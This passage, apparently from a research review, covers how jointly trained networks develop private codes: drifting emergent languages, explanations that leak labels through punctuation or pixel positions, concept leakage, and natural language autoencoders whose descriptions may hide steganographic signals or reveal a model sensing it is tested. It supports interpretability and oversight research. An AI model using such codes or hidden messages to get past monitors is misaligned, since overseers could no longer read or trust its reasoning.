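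They therefore also added a picture reward, for which another program scored how well the English matched the captioned photograph. This penalises a sentence about democracy attached to a picture of elephants. Using both rewards kept the English closest to a correct translation. Messages trained with the fluency reward alone were less accurate but scored slightly higher on a language model's measure of ordinary English, so an overseer who checked only for odd wording would have preferred them.

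The two rewards also improved the German, so drift was not necessary for a better result in this experiment. Training without them simply did nothing to discourage it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rewards helped by narrowing the range of codes that training had to search.

### Testing whether a listener uses a message

In a referential game, success well above chance shows that the listener uses the message, because it has no other way to identify the target. In tasks where agents can also act and observe the world around them, a good score may not show that they use each other's messages.

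Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication: positive signalling, where a message is statistically related to what the speaker sees or does, and positive listening, where the message changes what the listener does. They found that positive signalling can occur without positive listening.

In a game studied by Lowe and colleagues, two agents see a table of payoffs that changes at random every round, exchange symbols, and then act at the same time. After training, each agent's messages carried information about its own next action, which looks like an announcement of its plans. Agents with two possible actions scored 0.202 on a measure of this relationship, which is zero when message and action are unrelated. The researchers then trained new agents with every message replaced by a random symbol before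 delivery. The score was still 0.198, even though no agent could benefit from the original messages.

The relationship between an agent's messages and its actions was a by-product of the network's design. The same internal layers produced both, so they varied together whether or not another agent used the messages. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for messages and actions, the score fell to 0.028.

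If performance falls when the messages are removed after training, that does not prove the agents were listening to them. Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a blank message may be unfamiliar, so performance could fall even if the messages had never contained anything useful.

Another simple test is to look for a correlation between one agent's messages and the other's actions over many games, but this can miss real listening. Suppose the speaker always announces its action truthfully, and the listener chooses the best response. If the payoffs are random, the best response to a given announcement will be each of the listener's two actions in half the games. The average correlation is then zero, although the listener uses the message every time.

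Lowe and colleagues recommend intervening on the message instead. Keep one game fixed, give the listener each message the speaker might have sent, and record how the probabilities of the listener's actions change. Their measure, the causal influence of communication, is the mutual information between message m and action a,

Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

where p(a, m) is the speaker's probability of sending m multiplied by the listener's probability of taking action a when it receives m. They calculate this separately for each game before averaging, which avoids the problem with the payoffs. In their experiment, the result was within 2% of its lowest possible value in 89.3% of the games with two actions and 99.9% of those with eight, so the messages had almost no effect. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, also treats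 high causal influence as the evidence that communication has taken place.

Showing that a message affects an agent's behaviour doesn't establish what the message means. To investigate meaning, researchers have to change the content they believe the message describes, as Bouchacourt and Baroni did when they replaced photographs with noise. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) reports that interpreting an invented language takes a lot of manual analysis even in simple signalling games, and its method aims to reduce that work.

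### Language drift in current language models

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train several language models together. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes methods such as MAGRPO, which trains cooperating models jointly but lets each act separately afterwards. On a smaller scale, *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) teaches a speaker and a listener colour words separately, then trains them together on whether the listener identifies the right colour. Lee and colleagues trained their translators in a similar way.

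These methods create the conditions for drift, which *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) lists as a risk of training language models for reward. The paper suggests freezing some of a model's layers, limiting how much its weights change, or penalising departures from the original model. There is still little direct evidence about jointly trained modern models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) warns that training agents to cooperate can make their messages unreadable, but the experiments it cites as support, by Kottur's and Lee's teams, used far smaller networks.

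There is more recent evidence about single models. Before answering, many language models write out their reasoning, which amounts to a message from the model to itself. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied what happens to this text when training rewards only a correct final answer. They define drift as the average, over prompts x, of

D_KL( human text given x ‖ model's text given x )

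D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it becomes infinite if there is anything a person might write that the model never would.

Sullivan and Koller prove that training a model to imitate example solutions limits drift, but rewarding it for correct answers does not. The reason, as in Kottur's game, is that the reward does not depend on the wording of the reasoning. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model could achieve, and conclude that readable reasoning may conflict with performance.

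This last result is weaker than it sounds because of how Sullivan and Koller define drift. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that reasoned in faultless English but never made those mistakes would have infinite drift. They acknowledge that the change their theorem requires can be entirely in the answers, though they still count it as drift. They also don't establish how much drift practical training needs. Experimental results are mixed. Lee's translators did better when rewarded for ordinary English, while Sullivan and Koller cite a report that DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse when its developers penalised it for mixing languages.

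In their own experiments, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either for reward or on example solutions, with five runs per model for each method. To measure readability, they showed other language models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after training for reward than after training on example solutions, even when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. For the third model, Qwen, there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already answer about 61% of the problems correctly, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller think that drift occurs mainly when a model has to learn something new, although three models are too few to settle this.

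They also tested whether separate runs of the same model could read each other's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained for reward were worse at this than runs trained on examples, which suggests that each run's reasoning drifts in its own direction. Some of this difference is expected because the runs trained on examples all imitated the same solutions. Still, if the result holds for larger models, an overseer could not rely on a second copy with the same training to interpret the first.

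Strange text may still be useful to the model that writes it. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study in which removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced their performance. This is evidence that the models use those parts, but performance may also have dropped because reasoning with pieces missing is an unfamiliar input, which is the weakness Lowe and colleagues identified.

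Hidden messages are a more serious possibility than strange wording. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that badly specified rewards can lead language models to hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text.

Language models that learned from similar human text may still not share conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with unfamiliar partners in games where they could either signal by convention or accept a penalty to reveal information openly. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about the convention. Agents often recognised that revealing information openly was the safe option but chose to avoid the penalty, and they frequently could not agree on how to order the signals. These agents had not been trained together, so an overseer cannot assume that every failure with a new partner comes from a code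 that emerged in joint training.

Some designs make the conventions easier to inspect. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), two different language models play a referential game with their weights fixed, and only their written instructions change. Any code they develop has to appear in those instructions, where a person can look for it. Another approach trains agents to describe what they observe in human language. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), Toquebiau and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained this way worked better with new partners than agents that invented their own signals.

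*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing whether agents use terms in the same way. Agents apply each term to the same set of events, and the term is certified only if their disagreement stays below a set limit. They use only certified terms when they need to reach the same conclusion, and repeat the test later in case meanings have drifted. This reduced disagreement by 72 to 96% in simulations and by 51% in fine-tuned language models. The test would probably catch a word like "punk" if one agent still used it in the ordinary sense. If both agents had adopted the new meaning, they would agree perfectly and the word would pass, so the comparison also needs someone from outside the pair.

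## Explanations that give away the answer

A classifier is easier to check if it shows its evidence. In a selector-predictor system, a selector network reads the whole input and picks out a few words or pixels, and a predictor network classifies the input from those alone. The user sees the selected items as the explanation. Designers train the two networks together and rely on the predictor's accuracy to certify the explanation. A private code between the networks can raise that accuracy even when the selected items are poor evidence, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation is informative.

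Tao Lei and colleagues introduced this design for text in 2016. For an input x with D items, the selector produces a mask s, a list of D ones and zeros. The masked input m(x, s) keeps each item marked 1 and blanks out the rest. In a common version, training maximises

average of [ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s) ]

where q(y | m(x, s)) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct class y, R(s) grows with the number of items selected, and λ sets how much each one costs. The selector is the sender, the masked input is the message, and the person reading the explanation is the overseer.

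Words the selector leaves out can still affect the prediction, because the selector processes every word and any of them can influence which ones it keeps. Researchers often describe the unselected words as having no part in the prediction, but that is true only of the predictor, which never receives them.

### A comma for "positive"

Suppose the task is to decide whether a beer review is positive or negative, and every review contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector uses the full text to classify the review, then hides everything except the first comma if it classified the review as positive, or the first full stop if it classified it as negative. The predictor learns that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative". If the selector classifies 87 out of 100 reviews correctly, the predictor gets the same 87 right, but a person who sees only the punctuation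 mark learns nothing about the beer.

The length penalty, which is meant to keep explanations concise, favours this code. An honest explanation such as "huge tan head" uses three words, while the comma is only one item and works at least as well.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that selecting a single item is enough to convey the class whenever the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many items as classes. There are D + 1 masks that keep at most one of D items. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels therefore has 785 such masks, and only ten are needed to identify a digit from 0 to 9. Since each extra item lowers the score, the best possible pair of networks never selects more than one. Allowing up to two pixels gives 307,721 masks, enough to convey the probability of one of two classes to five decimal places. The theorem describes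 the best possible score, which actual training may not reach.

A selection can also hide part of the evidence. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If the troponin result is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the scan or only the X-ray. The predictor can then infer the result from which one it receives, even though troponin never appears in the explanation. In artificial data where one feature always decided which others mattered, three jointly trained methods selected that feature between 24% and 62% of the time.

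### Evidence in the leftover words

Yu, Chang and colleagues had already warned of the comma code in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). They reasoned that if a selection contains the evidence, the remaining words should be of little use, so they trained another predictor on those words. The reviews they used described the appearance of beers, and the selectors kept about eight words from each.

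They tested Lei's design and an "introspective" one, whose selector first classifies the review and then uses that answer to pick words, which makes it easy to encode the answer in the choice of words. They also trained a version of each with an adversary. In these versions, the predictor for the leftover words was trained alongside the selector, and the selector's score rose when that predictor did badly.

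| System | Accuracy on selected words | Accuracy on leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei's design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Lei's design with adversary | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective with adversary | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A predictor that read the full text scored 87.1%. The words the introspective system left out were nearly as informative as the whole review, and more informative than those left out by a random selection, even though the system looks almost perfect when judged by accuracy on the words it selected. On longer reviews, where annotators had marked the relevant passages, 68% of the words it selected were in those passages. Adding the adversary raised this to 86% and lowered accuracy by only one point, so a designer who compared accuracy alone would have chosen the system with worse explanations.

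Leftover words are indirect evidence, because a review may repeat its verdict in several places, so the words left after an honest selection can still be easy to classify. They also don't show how the predictor interprets the words it receives.

In another experiment, Lei's design mostly selected colours, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks had divided the colours into positive and negative groups. A colour is a plausible reason for an appearance rating, so a reader would be less suspicious of it than of a lone comma. It is also weaker evidence of a code, because some colours may really be associated with better ratings.

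### A predictor that never learned the code

Jethani and colleagues tested the selected items with an independent evaluator called EVAL-X. They trained it on inputs in which each item had an even chance of being hidden. The masks don't depend on the class, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the class from which items remain. It has to use the items' values, and would have to guess if it received only a comma.

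They applied this test to four methods on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two existing methods, L2X and INVASE, train the selector and predictor jointly, as does BASE-X, which was built for comparison. REAL-X, their proposed replacement, trains its predictor on random masks, just as the evaluator was trained, and trains its selector to choose pixels for that predictor.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent evaluator |
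|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X selected a single pixel from each picture. Its own predictor identified the digit from the pixel's position, while the evaluator did little better than guessing. BASE-X marked some 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none, so even a blank explanation could identify a digit.

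The researchers repeated the test on chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. The three joint methods scored at least 73% with their own predictors but only 52 to 54% with the evaluator, when guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' explanations for 50 X-rays from 1 (best) to 4. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

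This test depends on training the evaluator with random masks. A new evaluator trained on the selector's own choices would learn the same code from thousands of commas labelled "positive". The fresh-student comparison discussed later has the same problem. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to ROAR, an earlier test that retrains a model on masked inputs. *Don't be fooled* (2023) likewise warns that retrained evaluators can give high scores to methods that encode the class in the locations of the hidden items.

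### When the evaluator is wrong

The independent evaluator can also underrate a selection that doesn't give away the answer. During training on MNIST, it receives about 392 of the 784 pixels at a time and almost never only a handful, so its predictions from very small selections are extrapolations. This may have affected INVASE. Jethani and colleagues observed that it selected much the same pixels for every digit, so their positions could reveal little about the class. Some of its drop from 93.1% to 50.3% may therefore come from the evaluator predicting poorly from unfamiliar masks.

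To check the evaluator, they used artificial data with 11 features and trained a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. The evaluator gave every method a slightly lower score than these specialised models did. The largest difference was 0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and REAL-X came first either way. This is reassuring for 11 features, but the same check would be infeasible for 784 pixels.

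The opposite error is to pass a selection that encodes the answer. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such a selection in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. Their program classified a film review, then picked the words in it that were most typical of the predicted class, based on how often they appeared in positive and negative training reviews. Apart from the predicted class, it used no information about how the classifier had reached its answer.

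The classifier was right 92.5% of the time, and Hsia and colleagues treated a drop of more than 10% under the evaluator as a sign of encoding. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word per review, which revealed the encoding, but 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, so both of those passed. They also trained copies of the evaluator and let them vote on which words to select. Those selections passed with 50 or more words, so publishing the details of a test can make it easier to defeat.

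Whether these selections are a hidden code is debatable. Words typical of positive reviews are evidence of a positive review that a person could recognise. But they don't show how the classifier decided, and in a mixed review they leave out the evidence on the other side. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) distinguishes between two assumptions a reader may make, that the model summarised the text before deciding or that it decided first and then looked for a justification. A selector-predictor system guarantees neither. The evaluator checks only whether the selected items support the answer, not why the model gave it.

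Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, look directly for the extra predictive power of a selection. Roughly, a selection encodes the answer if knowing which items the selector chose helps to predict the class even when the values of those items are already known. Every review in the example contains a comma, so its presence is uninformative, but the selector's choice of it reveals the class. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a language model.

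Tests that use the original model to evaluate its own explanations are even easier to game. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that detected masked reviews and changed the model's confidence only on those. This raised the score of randomly highlighted words on a combined measure of explanation quality from −0.05 to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. The model's answers on ordinary reviews stayed the same.

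### From a chance pattern to an explanation

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show how such a code can begin in data with no misleading patterns. Let T be a feature such as a full stop, which is equally common in both classes. It carries no information about the class Y, but it can start to do so once a selector g chooses when to show it:

P(Y = positive | T) = P(Y = positive), but P(Y = positive | T, g) > P(Y = positive)

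If the predictor detects this difference, training rewards the selector for making it larger. In one real case, the entire explanation for a positive review was a full stop, though the researchers admit they picked this example for effect.

To test how readily a predictor learns such patterns, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only to keep about a tenth of each review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were essentially random. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on them, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58%. The researchers conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns, but its accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so it may have memorised the training snippets. The 58% may also be too low, because fragments were unfamiliar to a predictor trained on full reviews. The experiment shows that high training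 accuracy is weak evidence that the snippets are informative, but it does not show that the selector and predictor shared a working code.

Their remedy adds an attacker, a third network that looks for selections the predictor will misclassify. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review and cause a wrong prediction. The predictor then learns to give no clear prediction for the attacker's selections, which makes the full stop useless as a signal. Although each text result came from a single training run, the selected words matched those marked by people more closely in all nine settings tested on beer reviews, with F1 rising by up to 9 points.

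*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) develops a similar idea with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose photographs of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky, and the selector, Merlin, uses "sea" to mean a boat and "sky" to mean an island. An adversary, Morgana, can send the sky from a boat picture to the classifier, Arthur, which isn't told who sent it. Arthur learns to decline to answer when it receives either feature, so Merlin has to send something that distinguishes the two classes. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which extends this method, notes that the guarantee weakens when features are correlated in different ways in the two classes, because Merlin can then still succeed with features equally common in both.

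### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models explain an answer through concepts that people have named in advance. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes an encoder g that turns the input x into a list of concept values, ĉ = g(x), and a second network f that predicts the class from that list, ŷ = f(ĉ). A bird classifier might have concepts such as "yellow beak", each with a value from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

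Suppose two species both have yellow beaks, and the encoder gives the concept "yellow beak" a value of 0.97 for one and 0.99 for the other. Both values correctly mean "yes", so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that people can no longer read the value as just the probability that the concept is present.

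*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helped it predict that a person was male. This kind of leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to miss. To detect it, the paper compares how well the model's concept values and the true values predict the class. If the model's values predict it better, that indicates they carry extra information.

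*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a related measure to four designs, with one training run each. This measure is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than the true concept does. The standard design scored 0.052. CEM, which represents each concept with several numbers, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so a leakage score near zero doesn't show that a model's stated concepts play any part in its answer.

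Rounding each concept to yes or no before the second network receives it removes small differences, such as 0.97 against 0.99. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised limit on the information that gets through. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, some leakage remains even with yes-or-no concepts. For instance, the encoder can still pass on extra information by answering "yes" when the concept is absent, though this makes its predictions of that concept less accurate.

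Stricter limits can also make the model worse at its task. If the chosen concepts don't cover everything that distinguishes the classes, the missing information has to reach the second network some other way. Some designs provide a bypass, a connection that carries information from the input to the second network without passing through the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing the bypass can greatly reduce accuracy. Keeping it at least lets an overseer know that a second route exists, but the concepts then account for only part of the answer.

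## Text descriptions of a model's internal state

A concept bottleneck can only use concepts that people have listed in advance, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a language model's internal state in ordinary sentences. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the method in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes its use in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some safety tests, the descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested, although it never said so. An auditor who relies on these descriptions needs to know whether they mean what they appear to mean, because the two networks that produce them are trained jointly and could develop a private code.

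### From activation to text and back

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The activation holds information the model uses to predict what comes next, but a person can't read it.

The sender in an NLA, called the verbalizer, takes one activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The receiver, called the reconstructor, gets only the description and outputs a list of numbers ĥ, its estimate of the activation. Both start from the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The loss is the average squared error:

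L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in the two lists. This is a cycle-consistency loss like CycleGAN's, with text in place of the map.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

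Like the speaker in a referential game, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls. For open models, the researchers used GRPO, a method in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions, using gradient steps to reduce the squared error.

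Both updates happen on every batch of activations. Each update holds the other network fixed, but over many steps the two networks adapt to each other.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or its meaning to relate to the activation, so the relabelling argument applies. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the model's input passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that quoted whole sentences, but the passages used in training were longer than the descriptions, so a complete copy would not fit.

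### A supervised start and a penalty for leaving it

In early experiments, some runs "degenerated into garbled text even though FVE increased". This is direct evidence that the score can improve while the text becomes useless to a person, though the paper doesn't report how many runs did this or how far FVE rose.

The researchers responded by adding a supervised stage before joint training. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. They gave Claude only the passages, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. This stage typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. It also meant that the two networks already shared English as a code when joint training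 began.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also added a KL penalty, which lowers the verbalizer's reward as its writing moves away from that starting point:

reward = reconstruction reward − β · D_KL( current verbalizer ‖ starting verbalizer )

β sets the weight of the penalty. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives this penalized reward as the standard form for language models and explains how to estimate D_KL. The estimate is the average of log P − log Q over texts sampled from the current model, where P and Q are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to each text. The starting verbalizer would almost never write a garbled string, so Q is tiny and the penalty is large.

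The penalty is much smaller for a code made of ordinary sentences. Suppose the starting verbalizer would use any of eight wordings equally often for some activation, and training teaches it to pick one of them by a hidden rule. P is then 1 and Q is 1/8, so the penalty is β · log 8, or about 2.1β for three bits of hidden information. A hidden bit therefore increases the total reward if it raises the reconstruction reward by more than about 0.7β. False details could carry such bits. If the starting verbalizer can't identify the king a passage mentions, it will give several names similar probabilities, and the choice of name could come to encode something else.

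With the supervised start and the penalty, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 and the text stayed readable. It kept the layout of Claude's summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings. However, writing quality declined steadily, and false claims about the passage remained common throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimisation pressure would probably produce steganography eventually, but they did not observe this in their runs.

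### Rewriting the descriptions

One way to look for a code is to rewrite a description without changing its meaning and give the new version to the reconstructor. If the hidden information is in the choice or order of words, the FVE should drop sharply.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. They report only small drops in FVE, which did not grow during training. Removing contradictions and cutting the text to two or three sentences each reduced FVE substantially, possibly by more towards the end of training. They note that both edits remove information, so a drop is not clear evidence of a code. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the drop from removing contradictions suggests that the reconstructor may be getting something useful from false claims.

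*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports results from a similar test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The score measures how closely the original and reconstructed activations match in direction, not FVE. A score of 0 is expected when a reconstruction is compared with the wrong activation.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
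| Function words (such as "the" and "of") masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

Rewording a description preserves most of the score, but losing the content words eliminates almost all of it. Dingeto concludes that the score comes from the general meaning. A small part may still depend on particular words, because substituting synonyms lowers the score by 0.14. That drop could also come from imperfect synonyms, or from a reconstructor that works less well on unfamiliar wording.

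These rewrites can miss a code carried by the meaning of the text, because a paraphrase of a false statement is still false in the same way. If a pair of networks uses "market" to signal a forest, then "marketplace" and the French "marché" may carry the same signal. Finding such a code requires changing the meaning of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation to change how the model finished a couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Opus normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them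 to the model's own activation. When they added it at sufficient strength, Opus stopped writing "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, but it is good evidence that "rabbit" had roughly its ordinary meaning for the reconstructor.

Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in the descriptions from the Qwen system. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test misses some. The result suggests that most of the specific details in these descriptions are padding, since changing a detail that carried a strong signal should have damaged the reconstruction. The test could still miss a code spread thinly over many claims, because it changes only one claim at a time.

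Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from their own system's descriptions. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right topic did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. The results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

### Starting from false statements

If the supervised start determines what kind of text an NLA writes, starting with false summaries should produce false descriptions. Researchers outside Anthropic tested this on Qwen2.5-7B using the published training code. They asked Claude for false summaries related to each passage. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that they came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The team trained one NLA on these false summaries and another on ordinary ones, then gave both the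 same joint training.

They then ran both systems on 1,000 new passages and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each claim in the descriptions was "plausible", meaning true of the passage. The researchers avoided the word "true" because nobody knows exactly what the activation represents.

| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the supervised start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
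| Plausible claims after the supervised start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Joint training raised the first system's FVE by 0.09 and cut its share of plausible claims by almost two-thirds. It raised the second system's FVE by 0.35, but more than 99% of that system's claims remained implausible. The final FVEs were similar, at 0.70 and 0.68, although one system was about ten times as likely as the other to make a plausible claim. An overseer who saw only the final FVEs would have little reason to suspect this difference.

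The first of the researchers' two explanations for the false system's high FVE is that a correctly quoted final token carries most of the information. Each of Claude's summaries ends with a paragraph about the last token of the passage, and Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to lie. In the arpillera summary, it invented a list of seven grains but correctly gave the final word as "wheat". Earlier work had found that deleting the last paragraph of an NLA description ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other two has little effect. The researchers also trained an NLA using only the last paragraphs of the ordinary summaries for its initial supervised training. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds of joint training, compared with 780 rounds for the main systems. They describe this as a quick experiment and have limited confidence in it.

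If this explanation is right, the important information is stated openly in the text and the rest is padding. The 0.7% figure would then understate how much accurate information the text contains. The judge was told to give partial credit, but it seems to have given almost none to sentences that quoted the right word and were wrong about everything else.

The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in a regular way. If an NLA tends to call exercise blogs "books" and recipes "letters", the reconstructor can learn what each mistake indicates. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them. The mistakes would then be a hidden channel, because they would carry information that the reconstructor can use but a person reading the text would miss.

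The evidence for the last token is more direct but not conclusive. A system that starts from last paragraphs can reach 0.67, but the false system may have reached 0.68 in a different way. The team's other experiments give some indirect support to the second explanation. When they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, joint training removed the sentence from all descriptions in fewer than 100 rounds. When they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into its summaries, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 rounds. Descriptions in these systems could have at most 150 tokens, so useless text took up space that useful text could fill. The false claims remained under the same limit, which may be because they were useful or because training had found nothing better to put there.

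A clearer test would be to keep the last paragraph of a description from the false system and replace the other paragraphs with ones about a different passage. If the FVE fell, the false claims would be carrying information. The team did not report such a test.

Their results come from one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, compared with 100,000 in Anthropic's run on the same model. Anthropic's system for Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more accurate descriptions. According to the same team, its claims were plausible 64% of the time for general themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. A different judge produced those figures, so the comparison is rough. But the Opus system's FVE was only 0.61, another sign that a higher FVE doesn't mean more truthful text.

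### Identifying an activation without describing it

Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, and reported the same weakness. Chalnev trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on Qwen3-8B, also with a supervised start and a KL penalty. In one example, the description got the general situation right but the details wrong. It had Sarah giving away marbles, while the original text was about Alice giving apples to Bob.

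Chalnev also tested whether each description could be matched to its own activation in a set of 1,000, and this worked 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats this result as the earliest evidence that the training objective can identify activations without describing them. Linear probes, simple classifiers applied directly to the activation, were better than the descriptions at answering questions such as whether a text was positive or negative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally that a successful round trip shows that the text contains enough information to reconstruct the activation, but not that its claims are true.

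A false description that identifies an activation may not be a private code, because another reader might be able to use the same clues. To test for privacy, Dingeto built a small artificial setting in which the correct description was always known. Dingeto trained an eight-layer model on 120,000 short stories made from a template, each with a person, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activations came from a point in each story after the object but before the activity, so they could not contain the activity or the ending.

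In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror. The reconstruction depended on these false words. Changing "market" to another place lowered the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, but changing the correct name "Mia" lowered it by only 0.01. Codes of this kind appeared in all five ordinary training runs, even though the networks were first trained with supervision on correct descriptions. In one version, the code used a word for a detail that came later in the story, so the word could not have described anything in the activation.

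Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the pair. The share of claims in the coded positions that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims that had affected the score before still did, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at reading. The same pattern appeared when the new reconstructor had learned from descriptions with different phrasing. These results are much stronger evidence of a private code than a false statement alone.

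The artificial setting may have made codes unusually likely. The template required the verbalizer to name a place and an object even when the activation contained little information about them, so those words could carry other information. A verbalizer writing ordinary prose can omit details it cannot determine. Dingeto did not find such codes in the released Qwen system, where most of the missing details appeared to be absent from the activation.

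Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the verbalizer. During the model's training, small additional predictors have to recover chosen facts from its activations, which keeps those facts easy to read. New NLAs trained on these models stated the chosen facts correctly, and the codes disappeared in all five runs. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The verbalizer's words were true 44% of the time, up from 6%, but many false words still affected the reconstruction. RECAP also protects only facts chosen in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires further training.

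### Longer training and rewards for truth

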